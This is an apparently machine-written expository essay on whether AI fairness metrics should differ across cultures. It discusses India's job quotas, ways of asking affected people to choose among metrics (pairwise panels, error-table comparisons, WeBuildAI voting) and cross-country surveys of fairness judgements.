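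Superficial changes to a model can make things worse. Police in eight Indian states used a Western facial recognition model that its supplier had retrained on photographs of Indian film stars, who are mostly fair-skinned and able-bodied. In *Travelling ML Models Across Different Socio-Technical Contexts and Purposes*, Huyskes, Sapignoli and Primiero distinguish between a model that only travels to a new place and one that people translate by reworking its aims and tests as well as its data. They warn that a shallow translation can hide the original assumptions and make the system look legitimate. They also count a change of purpose as a kind of travel, so a police tool used to find missing children needs translating if it is then used to identify protesters, even within Delhi.

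This argument is stronger than the complaint that Western researchers use the wrong metric, but it is less convenient for a designer. Better phone access and a more sceptical press would help under any metric, and defenders of a common standard would welcome both. To show that the constraint itself should be different, localists need an example of an institution that treats groups in a way that fails the usual metrics, and India has one.

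### Reservations

Nearly everyone Sambasivan and colleagues interviewed brought up reservations, the quotas provided for in India's constitution, as a way to make algorithms fair. The quotas began as a remedy for Dalits and Adivasis and later grew to cover other disadvantaged castes, women, disabled people and religious minorities. The reserved share ranges from 30% to 80%, depending on the policy.

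The central government reserves a fixed percentage of its job vacancies for each category, and only people who can prove they belong to a category may fill its places. The government calls the Dalit castes Scheduled Castes and the Adivasis Scheduled Tribes. Other Backward Classes (OBCs) are a large set of castes that rank above Dalits but have also been disadvantaged. *Vacancies of Reserved Category* (2024), the Department of Personnel & Training's answer to a question in parliament, gives these three categories' shares of jobs filled by open competition across the country. Since 2019 the government has reserved a further 10% for poorer people outside these categories, known as Economically Weaker Sections.

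The table compares the quotas with the population figures in Sambasivan and colleagues' paper. The employment figures come from the department's 2024–25 annual report, as summarised in *Reserved Categories in Central Government Employment* by StriveEdge IAS, a coaching site for civil service candidates.

| Category | Share of population | Reserved share of central jobs | Share of central employees, January 2024 |
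|---|---|---|---|
| Scheduled Castes | 17% | 15% | 16.8% |
| Scheduled Tribes | 8% | 7.5% | 8.7% |
| Other Backward Classes | 40% | 27% | 26.3% |
| Economically Weaker Sections | not given | 10% | not reported |

The quotas for Dalits and Adivasis are close to their shares of the population, while the quota for OBCs is far below theirs. The three quotas total 49.5%, just under the 50% ceiling the Supreme Court set in 1992. The workforce as a whole comes close to all three targets, but the overall figures can hide differences between jobs. Members of the three categories hold about 52% of all central government posts but over 66% of the low-grade sanitation posts.

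### A 40% quota for the 150 applicants

Suppose now that the employer with 30 places is a public body, and that the law reserves 40% of them for group B. As before, group A has 100 applicants, 50 of them qualified, and group B has 50, of whom ten are qualified. Group B gets 12 places and group A gets 18. (In practice, members of a reserved group can often win open places too, but here the quota is an exact share.)

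The selection rate is 24% for group B (12 out of 50) and 18% for group A (18 out of 100). Group A's rate is 0.75 times group B's, which is below the four-fifths rule's threshold of 0.8. An auditor who ran the standard check would therefore flag a legally required quota as possible discrimination against group A.

The quota is a different kind of constraint from demographic parity. If $q$ is the reserved share and $n_A$ and $n_B$ are the numbers of applicants, then

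$$\frac{\text{A's selection rate}}{\text{B's selection rate}}=\frac{1-q}{q}\cdot\frac{n_B}{n_A}$$

The number of places cancels out, so with a fixed quota the ratio depends only on who applies. If four more members of group B had applied and been rejected, group B's selection rate would have fallen to 22.2%, the ratio would have risen to 0.81, and the employer would have passed the check with the same 30 hires.

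Demographic parity requires a group's share of places to match its share of applicants, while a reservation requires it to match a share fixed by law. The two agree here only when group B makes up 40% of the applicants. Suppose group B is 40% of the local population but only a third of the applicants, because many of its members had poor schooling or never heard about the job. The quota then makes up for some of the people who didn't apply. Demographic parity can't do this because its formula counts only applicants. Sambasivan and colleagues' interviewees described the same gap in the data, and it is the best technical argument for the quota.

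The quota in this example may still be unfair. Group B has only ten qualified applicants, so the employer must hire two unqualified people or leave two places empty, while turning away 32 qualified members of group A. Whether that is reasonable depends on why so few members of group B are qualified, and a 40% quota might be too high or too low. The four-fifths rule also has no legal force in India.

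The example also does not refute the common standard. The quota conflicts only with the four-fifths check, and the common standard allows preferential treatment. A defender of human rights can accept the quota and ask the Indian government to show that it is still needed.

Reservation also changes the computational problem. In India, joint procedures assign undergraduates to hundreds of programmes at dozens of universities, using test scores, students' ranked preferences and several quotas at once. Economists have studied this as matching under distributional constraints, but Sambasivan and colleagues found that fairness researchers had given it little attention. A single decision threshold for each group wouldn't be enough, because a student's place at one college affects who can get a place at another.

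Quotas also change, and Indians challenge them in court. The News Minute's *Karnataka HC strikes down 56% reservation* reports that on 12 October 2026 Karnataka's high court struck down a 2022 law that increased the quotas for Scheduled Castes and Scheduled Tribes. According to Deccan Chronicle's *Karnataka HC Strikes Down Enhanced SC/ST Quota Provisions, Cites 50% Ceiling* (2026), the court held that total quotas above 50% violated the constitution's articles on equality and discrimination. An engineer who had built the 56% figure into recruitment software would have had to revisit it.

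Eligibility is just as contested. Better-off members of the OBCs, known as the creamy layer, can't use the quota. A judgment on 11 March dealt with how to identify them. Hindustan Times' *March 11 OBC creamy layer quota order would not apply retrospectively* (2026) reports that the Supreme Court said in November that the ruling would not apply to past appointments and admissions. The government had warned of "complete chaos" if it did. A designer who follows local institutions gets a definite number to work with but has to keep checking that it is still the law.

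### Repair, relationships and other values

Some localists doubt that fairness should be the main concern. Wenzel, Kaufman and Dabbish (2023), in *Beyond Fairness*, argue that people who evaluate algorithms rely on it too heavily. They say the West gives fairness great weight, while many other cultures value it alongside several other virtues. Fairness is also easy to write as an equation, which suits computer scientists. They draw further values from moral psychology, including care, loyalty, respect for authority, purity and liberty.

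Fairness equations can miss harms that depend on people's past experiences. In one experiment, a voice assistant that met a fairness constraint by making errors at equal rates could still harm the mental health of some racial groups more than others, because people who had faced racism elsewhere experienced its mistakes differently.

Other traditions begin with relationships. Ubuntu, an ethic from southern Africa, holds that people become fully human through their ties to others, so it values the shared flourishing of a community. Someone who reasons this way might judge the employer by how its hiring affects relations between groups A and B, and could object to a perfectly balanced result that left them as rivals. Restorative justice is concerned with who owes repair to whom after a harm. Sambasivan and colleagues note that Aboriginal leaders in Australia speak more of reconciliation than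 of fairness. They also describe reservations as a restorative measure, meant to repair centuries of subordination. Such repair is a reason for the 12 places that comparing selection rates could not provide.

People who agree that group B is owed repair might still prefer better schools, land or an apology to a quota. Neither Ubuntu nor restorative justice specifies how many places an engineer should give group B, and turning either into a formula might lose what is distinctive about it. Wenzel and colleagues see an advantage in this difficulty, because designers who can't optimise for a value may leave more of the decision to people.

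They also warn that their list describes how people make moral judgements, not how they ought to behave. The warning matters in India, where ideas about purity and rank have long supported the caste system. Evidence that a population values authority is not a reason to build deference to it into a hiring system.

### Fourteen experts in ten countries

A newer interview study, *Lost in Translation* (Oguine, Oguine and colleagues, 2026), covers more of the world. The researchers interviewed 14 experts who knew both AI and a particular culture well. Three were from Bangladesh, two each from Nigeria and New Zealand, and one each from Mexico, Kenya, the United States, Zambia, Ghana, France and Jamaica. The researchers asked them to define five common terms from AI ethics, including fairness, "based on your cultural context".

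The experts tended to understand fairness as equity in access and representation rather than equal outcomes. One said, "you can't call it fair if people cannot even access it." A Kenyan who works on content moderation said people felt left behind because they had no chatbot that answered in Swahili. Others wanted local people to help design the systems they use. The usual metrics measure none of this, since they cover only people who have already applied.

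Access can be a matter of parity too, if the designer also counts qualified people who couldn't apply. Suppose group B has 30 qualified people, but 20 of them couldn't apply because the form was online and in English. Under equal opportunity, the employer hires half the qualified applicants from each group, which is five of group B's ten and 25 of group A's 50. If all of group A's qualified people were able to apply, half of them get a job, but only one in six of group B's do. An employer could measure that gap if it had a good estimate of how many qualified people couldn't apply. Representation among the designers is harder to express as parity, because it concerns who makes the decision.

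The interviews are good evidence that experts in several countries care about access, but weak evidence about how fairness differs from one culture to another. Oguine and colleagues approached 62 people and interviewed 14, so seven of the ten countries had only one participant. They also asked for definitions based on culture, which probably encouraged people to stress what was distinctive. One remark about privacy in Māori families is attributed to a participant listed under Bangladesh. The researchers acknowledge that the answers don't represent the cultures concerned. They add that the participants didn't reject the shared values, which fits Gabriel's hope for a consensus on principles about as well as it fits the local position.

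### India is not one culture

Sambasivan and colleagues' sample was larger but had a similar limit. They sought out people who worked with marginalised groups, and they held all the interviews in English, which about a tenth of Indians understand. The interviews therefore can't establish how common a problem is or what most Indians think of quotas. For many of the findings, though, it is enough to show that a problem exists, which the interviews can do. For example, a few women borrowing in their brothers' names are enough to show that a lender's records can be wrong about gender. The researchers also backed up many of the accounts with published studies and official statistics.

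The reliance on India is a more serious weakness. Sambasivan and colleagues think other countries may share their concerns, and the Kenyan and Ghanaian experts' complaints about access suggest that some do. But India is unusual in having a constitutional remedy with official categories and published percentages. Many countries have no such percentages for a designer to copy. Studying local institutions there would still help identify the disadvantaged groups, but might not help much in choosing a metric.

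Advocates of localism can also repeat the mistake they criticize by replacing one set of values for the world with one set for each country. Even within Karnataka, the legislature wanted a higher quota than the high court would allow. Sambasivan and colleagues partly avoid this problem by starting from oppressed communities rather than the nation. Walzer's answer was that a society divided over the meaning of a good should give its members ways to express and settle their disagreement.

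Both answers depend on hearing from the people concerned, but so far most of the input has come from experts. Sambasivan and colleagues interviewed specialists partly as stand-ins for a wider community, and the five researchers acknowledged that they all came from privileged classes or castes. Oguine and colleagues list marginalised and non-expert communities as a subject for future work.

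## The case for asking affected people first

Some researchers think nobody should choose a fairness constraint before hearing from the people it will affect. Even if a firm in Osaka that screens applicants respected every human rights covenant and hired experts on Japanese society, it would still have to pick a metric and decide how large a gap between groups to tolerate. On this view, neither the covenants nor the experts have the authority to settle those questions for the applicants, so the firm should find out what the applicants consider fair before it changes its data, training or thresholds.

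### Legitimacy and knowledge

One argument for asking affected people first is that they have a right to take part in the decision. *WeBuildAI* (Lee, Kusbit and colleagues, 2019) calls a policy legitimate when the people subject to it have good reason to support it. In a democracy, taking part in the decision often gives them that reason, and the paper argues for similar participation in decisions about algorithms that allocate work, school places or donations. *An Algorithmic Framework for Fairness Elicitation* (Jung, Kearns and colleagues, 2020) objects that researchers keep proposing definitions of fairness without first settling who gets to define it. Asking affected people answers the charge of value imposition more directly than the rival positions do, because applicants have no more say in a constraint that a company derives from expert interviews than in an imported one.

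But legislatures and courts have legitimacy too. India's constitution has a stronger claim to legitimacy than a panel of two dozen volunteers, and reservations would remain legitimate even if the panel voted against them. The case for asking affected people first is strongest where the law leaves a choice open, as it often does with the fairness metric and the size of the permitted gap.

The other argument is that affected people know things designers don't. Lee and colleagues mention a program for scheduling school start times in Boston. The developers and policymakers had tried to reduce racial disparities but overlooked other things that mattered to the people affected. Those people objected, and the city never adopted the program. In earlier research by Lee and Su Baykal on dividing up tasks, a designer could not have guessed what each group would want. Some groups wanted a random draw,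 some wanted to satisfy everyone's preferences to a similar degree, and others also wanted everyone to work for about the same time.

People can often recognise unfair treatment even when they can't state a rule for it. Jung and colleagues give the example of Serena Williams, whom an umpire penalised for her words in the 2018 US Open final. James Blake, another professional player, wrote that he had said worse and not been penalised. He didn't need a theory of fairness to see a problem, because he could compare her treatment with his own.

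The two arguments don't always support asking the same people. Doctors may know a great deal about the harm caused by a missed diagnosis, but asking only doctors gives patients no say. In *Fair Performance Metric Elicitation*, Hiranandani, Narasimhan and Koyejo (2020) would accept answers from one expert, a group of experts or a whole population of users. They also suggest releasing two versions of an internet service and inferring which one the population prefers from how much people use each. That might produce useful information, but people who don't know they are answering a question haven't taken part in the decision.

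*Stakeholder Participation in AI* (2021) distinguishes several traditions of involving people, including social choice, which combines preferences mathematically, and participatory democracy, which brings citizens into public decisions. Most detailed proposals for eliciting people's views on fairness take the mathematical approach.

### Comparing pairs of people

Jung and colleagues deliberately avoid asking people to vote on demographic parity or equalized odds, because what people consider fair may not fit any simple formula. They ask about individuals. A panel member sees the records of two applicants, say Meera and Arun, and chooses one of four answers:

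- the system should treat them alike
- Meera should do at least as well as Arun
- Arun should do at least as well as Meera
- the system may treat them differently, without any constraint.

Each panel member judges many pairs and needs no knowledge of how the model works. Their answers don't have to agree with each other's, or even with their own earlier answers. The software then looks for the most accurate model that respects the answers closely enough:

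$$\min_{D,\ \alpha_{ij}\ge 0}\ \mathrm{err}(D,S)$$

$$\text{such that}\quad \mathbb{E}_{h\sim D}\big[h(x_i)-h(x_j)\big]\le \alpha_{ij}+\gamma\quad\text{for every pair } i,j$$

$$\text{and}\quad \frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{i,j} w_{ij}\,\alpha_{ij}\le \eta$$

Here $S$ is the set of past cases and $\mathrm{err}$ is the share of them that the system gets wrong. $D$ is a lottery over models, so the average of $h(x_i)$ is person $i$'s chance of a favourable decision. The weight $w_{ij}$ is the share of the panel who think person $j$ should do at least as well as person $i$, and $|A|$ is the number of pairs they judged. The designer allows each pair a gap of up to $\gamma$, and $\alpha_{ij}$ is any excess beyond that. The limit $\eta$ applies to the average excess, weighted by $w_{ij}$.

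Suppose Arun went to an expensive school and Meera to a poor one, and six of ten panel members say that Meera should do at least as well as Arun. The model gives Arun a 70% chance of a job and Meera 30%. If $\gamma$ is 0.1, the gap exceeds it by 0.3, and multiplying by the 0.6 of the panel who favored the constraint gives 0.18. If the panel judged four pairs and the model satisfies the other three, the average is 0.045. If $\eta$ is 0.04, the model fails because the average is above $\eta$, and the software must narrow the gap between Arun and Meera from 40 percentage points to just under 37. If $\eta$ were zero, it would have to narrow the gap to 10 points.

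The software solves the problem with two opposing procedures. One picks the best model given the current penalties, and the other raises the penalty on pairs whose gap is still too wide. Over many rounds, the average of the chosen models comes close to the best one that meets the constraint. Jung and colleagues proved this, assuming the software can solve ordinary prediction problems. They also proved that with enough cases and enough judged pairs, the result holds approximately for people the panel never saw.

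One advantage of the method in unfamiliar societies is that it needs no list of protected attributes. It also gives designers a way to find out who counts as similar, which Dwork's rule about similar individuals left open, and nobody has to put a number on the distance between two people. Panel members can give one-sided answers. A member who thinks that marks from a poor school understate ability can say so whenever such a pair comes up. If the designer also wants a group metric, the software can combine it with the panel's answers.

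However, panel members can only compare people, so they can say that Meera should do as well as Arun, but not that both should have a job. Jung and colleagues deliberately chose this limit and explain it with a remark attributed to the philosopher Sidney Morgenbesser after police broke up a campus protest. He said the police had treated him unjustly by hitting him without cause, but not unfairly, since they did it to everyone. The software also measures accuracy against the recorded outcomes, so a biased definition of "qualified" remains unless the panel's answers happen to counteract it. And a panel can respond only to what the records contain, so it can't take caste into account if they leave it out.

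The designer also sets $\gamma$ and $\eta$. In the example, those choices mattered as much as the panel's answer, because the same six votes could require a gap of ten points or allow one of almost 37.

### Comparing error tables

Researchers can also ask people to compare whole systems, a method called metric elicitation. People look at two confusion matrices, which are tables that count how many qualified and unqualified people each system accepts and rejects, and say which system they would rather have. After enough answers, the software can infer how much weight they give to each kind of error. Hiranandani and colleagues chose comparisons because people are often inaccurate when they give absolute ratings.

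The simplest version ignores groups. Ali, Upadhyay and colleagues (2022), in *Metric Elicitation; Moving from Theory to Practice*, built the first working interface, which ten people tried on a cancer diagnosis task. It shows the results of two systems side by side as diagrams, with the numbers out of 100 patients. The software assumes that each person is maximising

$$\phi = a_0\,TN + (1-a_0)\,TP$$

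where $TP$ is the share of patients whose cancer the system correctly detects, $TN$ is the share it correctly clears, and $a_0$ is the weight to find. The weight translates directly into a decision threshold. Someone whose $a_0$ is 0.14 would want the system to flag every patient with at least a 14% chance of cancer. The software therefore only has to search for a threshold. It asks four questions about five evenly spaced thresholds, keeps the half of the range that contains the person's favourite, and starts again. Getting from the full range to one narrower than 0.05 takes five rounds, or 20 questions.

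Hiranandani and colleagues extended this to fairness. For a yes-or-no decision and two groups, their metric is

$$\Psi=(1-\lambda)\,(a_1 r_1+a_2 r_2)+\lambda\,\big(b_1\,|r_1^A-r_1^B|+b_2\,|r_2^A-r_2^B|\big)$$

where $r_1$ is the false negative rate and $r_2$ the false positive rate, overall or in the group shown. $\Psi$ is a cost, so lower is better. The $a$ weights express how bad each error is, the $b$ weights how bad it is for the groups to differ in that error, and $\lambda$ how much such differences matter compared with the errors themselves. If all the weight in the second bracket falls on $b_1$, the person cares about equal opportunity. If it is split between $b_1$ and $b_2$, the person cares about some form of equalized odds.

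The software finds the weights in three stages:

1. It compares systems that treat both groups identically. The second bracket is then zero, so the answers reveal only the $a$ weights.
2. It compares systems that accept everyone in one group, or reject everyone, while varying what happens to the other. The direction of every gap is then known, which makes the $b$ weights easy to work out.
3. It searches for $\lambda$ in the same way as for a threshold.

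The designer can then train a model to minimise $\Psi$, or use $\Psi$ to rank existing models.

The approach is mathematically neat but demands a lot of people. In the second stage, they have to judge systems that nobody would build. At the precision Hiranandani and colleagues used, their formula implies several hundred questions for two groups and more than 2,000 for five, because each pair of groups has its own weights. They tested the method on simulated people whose preferences had exactly the form it assumes, and recovered those preferences closely.

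Not everyone's preferences will follow $\Psi$. In the example of the 150 applicants, equal opportunity and demographic parity both turn away 30 of the 60 qualified applicants and give no job to an unqualified person, so the first bracket of $\Psi$ is the same for both. But the groups' false negative rates are equal under equal opportunity and differ by 60 percentage points under demographic parity, which turns away qualified applicants only from group A. So no choice of weights can make $\Psi$ favour demographic parity. If an activist preferred it here to make up for past exclusion, the software would have to treat her answer as a mistake.

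With metric elicitation, some choices about fairness are made before anyone is consulted. The method assumes that fairness means similar error rates across groups, and that the label "qualified" can be trusted. It also requires groups that don't overlap, so a designer who cares about both caste and gender would have to make Dalit women a separate group, which means still more questions to ask people.

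### Letting models vote

Jung and colleagues can weight answers by how many people gave them, but combining conflicting answers is not their main interest. Lee and colleagues designed a framework, WeBuildAI, that centres on this problem. It gives each participant a computer model of their preferences, and the models vote on every decision. *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* (2017) had already tried the idea on moral dilemmas for self-driving cars.

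Lee and colleagues worked for a year with 412 Food Rescue, a nonprofit in Pittsburgh. When a shop has food that will soon expire, the organisation's dispatchers choose a food pantry, shelter or other recipient, and a volunteer drives the food there. Dispatchers often chose whichever recipient was convenient, and a fifth of the recipient organisations received 70% of the donations. Sending food to the nearest recipient saves volunteers time, but because donors are often in wealthier areas, it can favour recipients whose clients need the food less.

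The 23 participants were staff, volunteers, donors and people who worked for recipient organisations. They built the algorithm in these steps:

1. The researchers took eight factors from earlier interviews about fair allocation, including travel time, the poverty rate in the recipient's neighbourhood and the number of weeks since its last donation. They left out addresses and types of organisation, which might have prompted guesses about clients' race, gender or age.
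2. Each participant answered 40 to 50 questions about which of two imaginary recipients should get a donation. The software inferred how much weight the participant gave each factor.
3. Participants could also write a scoring rule of their own. Of the 15 who completed every session, ten preferred the model that the software had inferred and five preferred their own rule.
4. For each donation, every participant's model ranks all the available recipients. The Borda rule turns the rankings into points, so that with $m$ recipients, the one in position $k$ gets $m-k$ points.
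5. A dispatcher sees the 12 recipients with the most points, along with the reasons for their scores, and makes the final choice.

The participants also decided how much influence each group should have. All but one thought it should depend on a person's role. On average, they gave staff 46% of the votes, recipient organisations 24%, volunteers 19% and donors 11%. Almost everyone, including the donors themselves, ranked donors last or tied for last.

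Lee and colleagues then ran the algorithm on 1,760 past donations. On a scale from 0 (all recipients get the same number of donations) to 100 (one recipient gets everything), inequality fell from 68 under the dispatchers to 42. The half of recipients who received the least got about 20% of the donations instead of 5%. The median trip fell from 6.15 miles to 5.5, and the median poverty rate in the neighbourhoods served rose from 18.3% to 21.6%.

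A random draw would have spread the food even more evenly, with a score of 32, so the better evidence for the algorithm is that it reached poorer areas without longer trips. But this was a simulation, in which no volunteer could turn down a trip. It also compared the algorithm only with the dispatchers and a random draw. A sensible formula written by the staff might have done equally well, in which case the participants would have added legitimacy but not improved the results.

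WeBuildAI produces a ranking for each decision, not a fairness constraint, although Lee and colleagues suggest that it could also balance merit and equity in hiring. People can vote on a rule more directly. *Komitee Equal Shares* (2025) describes a public budgeting scheme in which citizens first vote on how much of the money individual votes will control and how much weight each policy field will have. An algorithm then allocates the money. A public employer could similarly let people vote on a reserved share or a permitted gap. *Scaling Participation in Modular AI Systems* (2026) proposes Borda voting for AI systems built from models that different people contribute, but the researchers ran their systems centrally and did not put the voting into practice.

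### Same votes, different winners

Any scheme that combines people's preferences needs a rule for combining them. Suppose the firm with 30 places asks 100 people to rank four metrics, and the voters fall into three groups whose members all give the same ranking as the rest of their group.

| Voters | 1st choice | 2nd choice | 3rd choice | 4th choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 job seekers from group A | Equal opportunity | Equalized odds | Demographic parity | Quantitative parity |
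| 35 job seekers from group B | Quantitative parity | Demographic parity | Equalized odds | Equal opportunity |
| 25 of the firm's employees | Demographic parity | Quantitative parity | Equalized odds | Equal opportunity |

Under plurality voting, the metric with the most first choices wins. Under the Borda rule, a first choice is worth three points, a second choice two and a third choice one.

| Metric | First choices | Borda points |
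|---|---|---|
| Equal opportunity | 40 | 120 |
| Equalized odds | 0 | 140 |
| Demographic parity | 25 | 185 |
| Quantitative parity | 35 | 155 |

Equal opportunity wins the plurality vote but comes last under the Borda rule, because 60 of the 100 voters like it least. Demographic parity wins under the Borda rule. Group B gets five jobs under equal opportunity and ten under demographic parity, so the choice of voting rule determines whether group B gets the other five.

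There is a good case for demographic parity here, since in head-to-head votes it would beat equal opportunity and equalized odds by 60 to 40, and quantitative parity by 65 to 35. Someone could still defend plurality voting as simpler and more familiar, and a firm that announced its voting rule only after seeing the rankings could choose the winner. This kind of problem made Gabriel wary of formulas for combining preferences.

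Voters can also gain by misreporting what they want. Suppose all 40 job seekers from group A put equalized odds first and equal opportunity second, and ten of them also move demographic parity to last place. Equalized odds, which they all prefer to demographic parity, then wins by 180 points to 175. Lee and colleagues think this kind of manipulation is nearly impossible in WeBuildAI because each person's model is used in many decisions that nobody can predict, but a single vote on a metric doesn't have that protection.

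### Discussing it first

The Alan Turing Institute's workbook for British civil servants relies on discussion and judgement rather than a formula for adding up opinions. Leslie and colleagues start before a system exists, saying that a project's goals, and the decisions about where, when and how to use AI, should fit the "aims, expectations, and sense of justice" of the people it affects. British equality law also requires public bodies to consider an AI system's likely effect on people with protected characteristics before adopting it. The workbook suggests gathering evidence from service users and community groups, among other sources. If the evidence suggests that the system would discriminate unlawfully, the public body should not use it.

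The project team then selects a metric. The workbook covers the main options, including counterfactual fairness, under which a person would have received the same decision if they had belonged to another group. In its exercises, teams practise choosing between metrics for a particular use, such as a system that helps diagnose heart failure, and consider the practical consequences of each. Where one model is more accurate overall but another works better for a marginalised group, the team should ask affected people, if possible, which trade-off they would accept. The team checks that the metric is lawful, with expert help if needed, and makes the metric and the reasons for it available to those affected. After launch, the team monitors the results and may have to change or withdraw the system.

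Discussion can bring up problems that fixed questions exclude. For example, qualified people who couldn't use an online form in English could say so at a meeting, but not if they were only asked to compare two applicants or two error tables. Discussion also lets people give reasons and change their minds, and a team that hears the reasons may find a remedy that wasn't among the original options.

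The weakness of the Turing process is that the team doesn't have to act on what it hears. Two honest teams could hold the same meetings and choose different metrics, and the people who attended would have no calculation to check. Lee and colleagues call this kind of participation mediated, because an organisation uses people's views to inform its choice but keeps control of the result. They think direct participation, in which people's answers go straight into the algorithm, suits situations where trust is critical.

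### What the designer has already decided

None of these procedures begins with a blank page. The table shows who makes some of the main choices in each one.

| Procedure | Which groups? | Which metric? | How large a gap? | Should an algorithm do this at all? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparing people | No list needed | Panel's answers replace it | Designer sets the limits | Not asked |
| Comparing error tables | Designer lists them | Inferred from answers, but only from metrics based on error rates | Answers set a trade-off, with no fixed limit | Not asked |
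| Models that vote | Researchers select factors instead | Participants' rankings replace it | No limit set | Not asked |
| Discussion | Team starts from the legal list | Team chooses after consulting | Team decides | Open to discussion |

The question in the last column matters most for the argument from legitimacy. Someone who thinks a machine should not screen job applicants cannot express this by choosing between two error tables. Her answers would help calibrate a system she rejects, and the firm could report that it had consulted her. 412 Food Rescue had wanted an algorithm from the start, partly because a dispatcher could face more than 100 donations in a day. But a person would still make the final choice, a safeguard that most participants valued.

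The designer also decides whom to ask, and this decision can't be left to the people asked. Lee and colleagues recruited volunteers by email. All the participants were white except one, who was Asian, which they say reflects the makeup of Pittsburgh's volunteers and nonprofit staff. They did not include the people who eat the food, because those people rarely know how it reaches them and the nonprofit had no contact details for them. Staff of pantries and shelters spoke on their behalf. These reasons were practical and sensible, and Lee and colleagues planned to include clients later, but the people with the most at stake were absent when the participants divided up the votes.

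## Do judgements of fairness differ between countries

If job applicants in Paris, Osaka and Chicago all wanted the same fairness constraint, a firm could consult a few hundred of them and use the answer everywhere. Until recently, there was almost no evidence on whether they do. Sasaki and colleagues reviewed earlier surveys about choosing between fairness metrics, and each had covered fewer than 300 people in a single country.

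### A survey in four countries

Sasaki and colleagues hired a marketing company to recruit 1,000 people in each of China, France, Japan and the United States, matching each country's mix of ages and genders. The respondents read explanations of quantitative parity, demographic parity, equal opportunity and equalized odds, and answered two test questions about each. They then considered three cases:

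- **Hiring.** A sales company is choosing among applicants, most of whom are men. In the past, men have sold more in their first year.
- **Art prize.** A teacher wants to reward students for their own work, but some have parents who are artists and may have helped.
- **Employee award.** A sales manager is giving out awards halfway through the year. Most of the staff are men, but here the women have sold more in the past.

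For each case, respondents rated their agreement with using each metric, then chose one metric or proposed a different rule. The country they lived in influenced the choice more than their gender, religion or any other characteristic in the survey. French respondents most often chose quantitative parity, while Japanese and American respondents most often chose equal opportunity. Chinese respondents most often chose equalized odds, although their choice varied with the case. Across the four countries, men leaned slightly towards demographic parity and women towards equalized odds. Religion made little difference within a country, and people of the same religion chose differently in different countries, so national institutions and politics may matter more than faith.

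In the example of 30 jobs and 150 applicants, the Chinese, Japanese and American favourites would all lead to the same hires if the firm could recognise qualified people, but the French favourite would change them to 15 from each group.

The countries differed less in what people would accept than in what they liked best. On average, respondents in every country agreed with using most of the metrics. Those in China, Japan and the US disagreed slightly more with quantitative parity than with the other metrics, while French respondents rated all four metrics about equally. A company might therefore find it easier to choose a rule that people in every country would accept than to identify each country's favourite.

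Japanese answers were closer to American answers than French answers were, although Sasaki and colleagues had expected China to resemble Japan and France to resemble the US. Four countries are too few to establish a different grouping, but the result counts against designing one constraint for the East and another for the West.

### Did the respondents understand the metrics?

Sasaki and colleagues analysed only the respondents who got at least four of the eight test questions right. That left 512 people in China, 496 in Japan, 284 in the US and 241 in France, together 38% of the original 4,000. The company had matched the full samples to each country's population, but the people who passed may not be typical of their country's population. A percentage from a random sample of 241 also has a margin of error of about six points.

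The pass mark was also low. Each question had four possible answers, so someone who guessed every time had about an 11% chance of passing. If everyone either understood enough to pass or guessed throughout, then among those who passed, about 40% of the French respondents, a third of the Americans and about an eighth of the Chinese and Japanese would have been guessing. The real proportions are unknown, since many people probably understood some of the metrics and not others.

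A respondent could also pass by answering only the questions on quantitative and demographic parity, without understanding the other two metrics. This weakens the comparison of China with Japan and the US, which depends on respondents being able to tell equalized odds from equal opportunity. Sasaki and colleagues acknowledge that their respondents may not have separated the two well, and cite earlier research in which non-experts found equalized odds hard to understand. The wording may not have helped, since the published English questionnaire repeats the definition of quantitative parity in its explanation of demographic parity, although the worked example below it is correct.

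They offer several explanations for the French result. French people may really think equal numbers are fairest, perhaps because affirmative action in France often aims for a balanced workforce. But quantitative parity is also the easiest metric to understand, and it came first in the list of answers, so careless respondents may have picked it.

Confusion alone is unlikely to explain the difference, because nearly as few Americans passed the test and they did not favour quantitative parity. Education doesn't seem to explain it either. Quantitative parity was popular among people who hadn't finished high school and people with some further study but no bachelor's degree, but only 80 of the original 1,000 French respondents were in those two groups, compared with 426 in Japan. So the French preference may well be real, but a firm would want to see it repeated with clearer explanations and the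 answers in random order before giving each group 15 places in Paris.

### Dividing six dollars in 60 countries

Economists have much better evidence on the simpler question of when people think it fair for one person to earn more than another. In *Fairness Across the World*, Almås, Cappelen and colleagues (2025) report an experiment with more than 65,000 people in 60 countries. According to AlphaGalileo's press release *Luck or merit?*, the Quarterly Journal of Economics published the study in September 2026.

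The polling company Gallup recruited representative samples in 2018, with at least 1,000 people per country. Each person made one real decision about two strangers who had done a job online. One worker had received the equivalent of six dollars and the other nothing. The respondent could leave the money as it was, move some of it or split it equally. What varied was the information they received:

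- In the luck version, a lottery had decided who got the money.
- In the merit version, the more productive worker got it.
- In the cost version, a lottery had decided, but half of any money the respondent moved would be lost, so an equal split left each worker with two dollars.

If the workers end up with $x$ and $y$, the researchers measure the inequality as

$$e=\frac{|x-y|}{x+y}$$

Inequality is scored as 1 if the money is left alone, 0.5 if a quarter of it is moved at no cost, and 0 if it is split equally. In an early presentation of the results under the same title, Almås, Cappelen and colleagues (2020) calculated that average inequality was 0.26 higher when merit, rather than luck, determined the earnings. The same increase would result if 26 people in every 100 switched from an equal split to leaving one worker with everything. Adding a cost to moving money raised average inequality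 by only 0.05.

Most of the world agrees that merit justifies inequality better than luck does, and countries disagree mainly about inequality that comes from luck. The table shows how the four countries in Sasaki and colleagues' survey, plus India and Norway, ranked in the 2020 results. People in the country ranked 1 accepted the least inequality, and people in the country ranked 60 accepted the most.

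| Country | Rank when luck decided | Rank when merit decided | Favourite metric in Sasaki and colleagues' survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norway | 1 | 9 | not surveyed |
| France | 9 | 17 | Quantitative parity |
| Japan | 25 | 39 | Equal opportunity |
| United States | 28 | 57 | Equal opportunity |
| India | 58 | 36 | not surveyed |
| China | 60 | 58 | Equalized odds |

Americans and Chinese were almost equally willing to let the better worker keep everything, but differed widely on whether a lottery winner should. France was the most egalitarian of the four surveyed countries in both cases, and Japan was close to the US on luck. This broadly fits the survey of metrics and makes the French preference for equal numbers a little more credible. However, ranks exaggerate small gaps in the middle of the list, and how someone splits six dollars between two strangers doesn't show how many men and women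 they think a company should hire.

The 60 countries show some division between rich Western countries and the rest. Almås, Cappelen and colleagues (2022), in *Attitudes to inequality*, found that people outside the OECD accepted more inequality from luck, and less from merit, than people inside it. There were many exceptions, including Jordan and Egypt, which were among the five countries least willing to accept inequality from luck, and Czechia, which was among the ten most willing.

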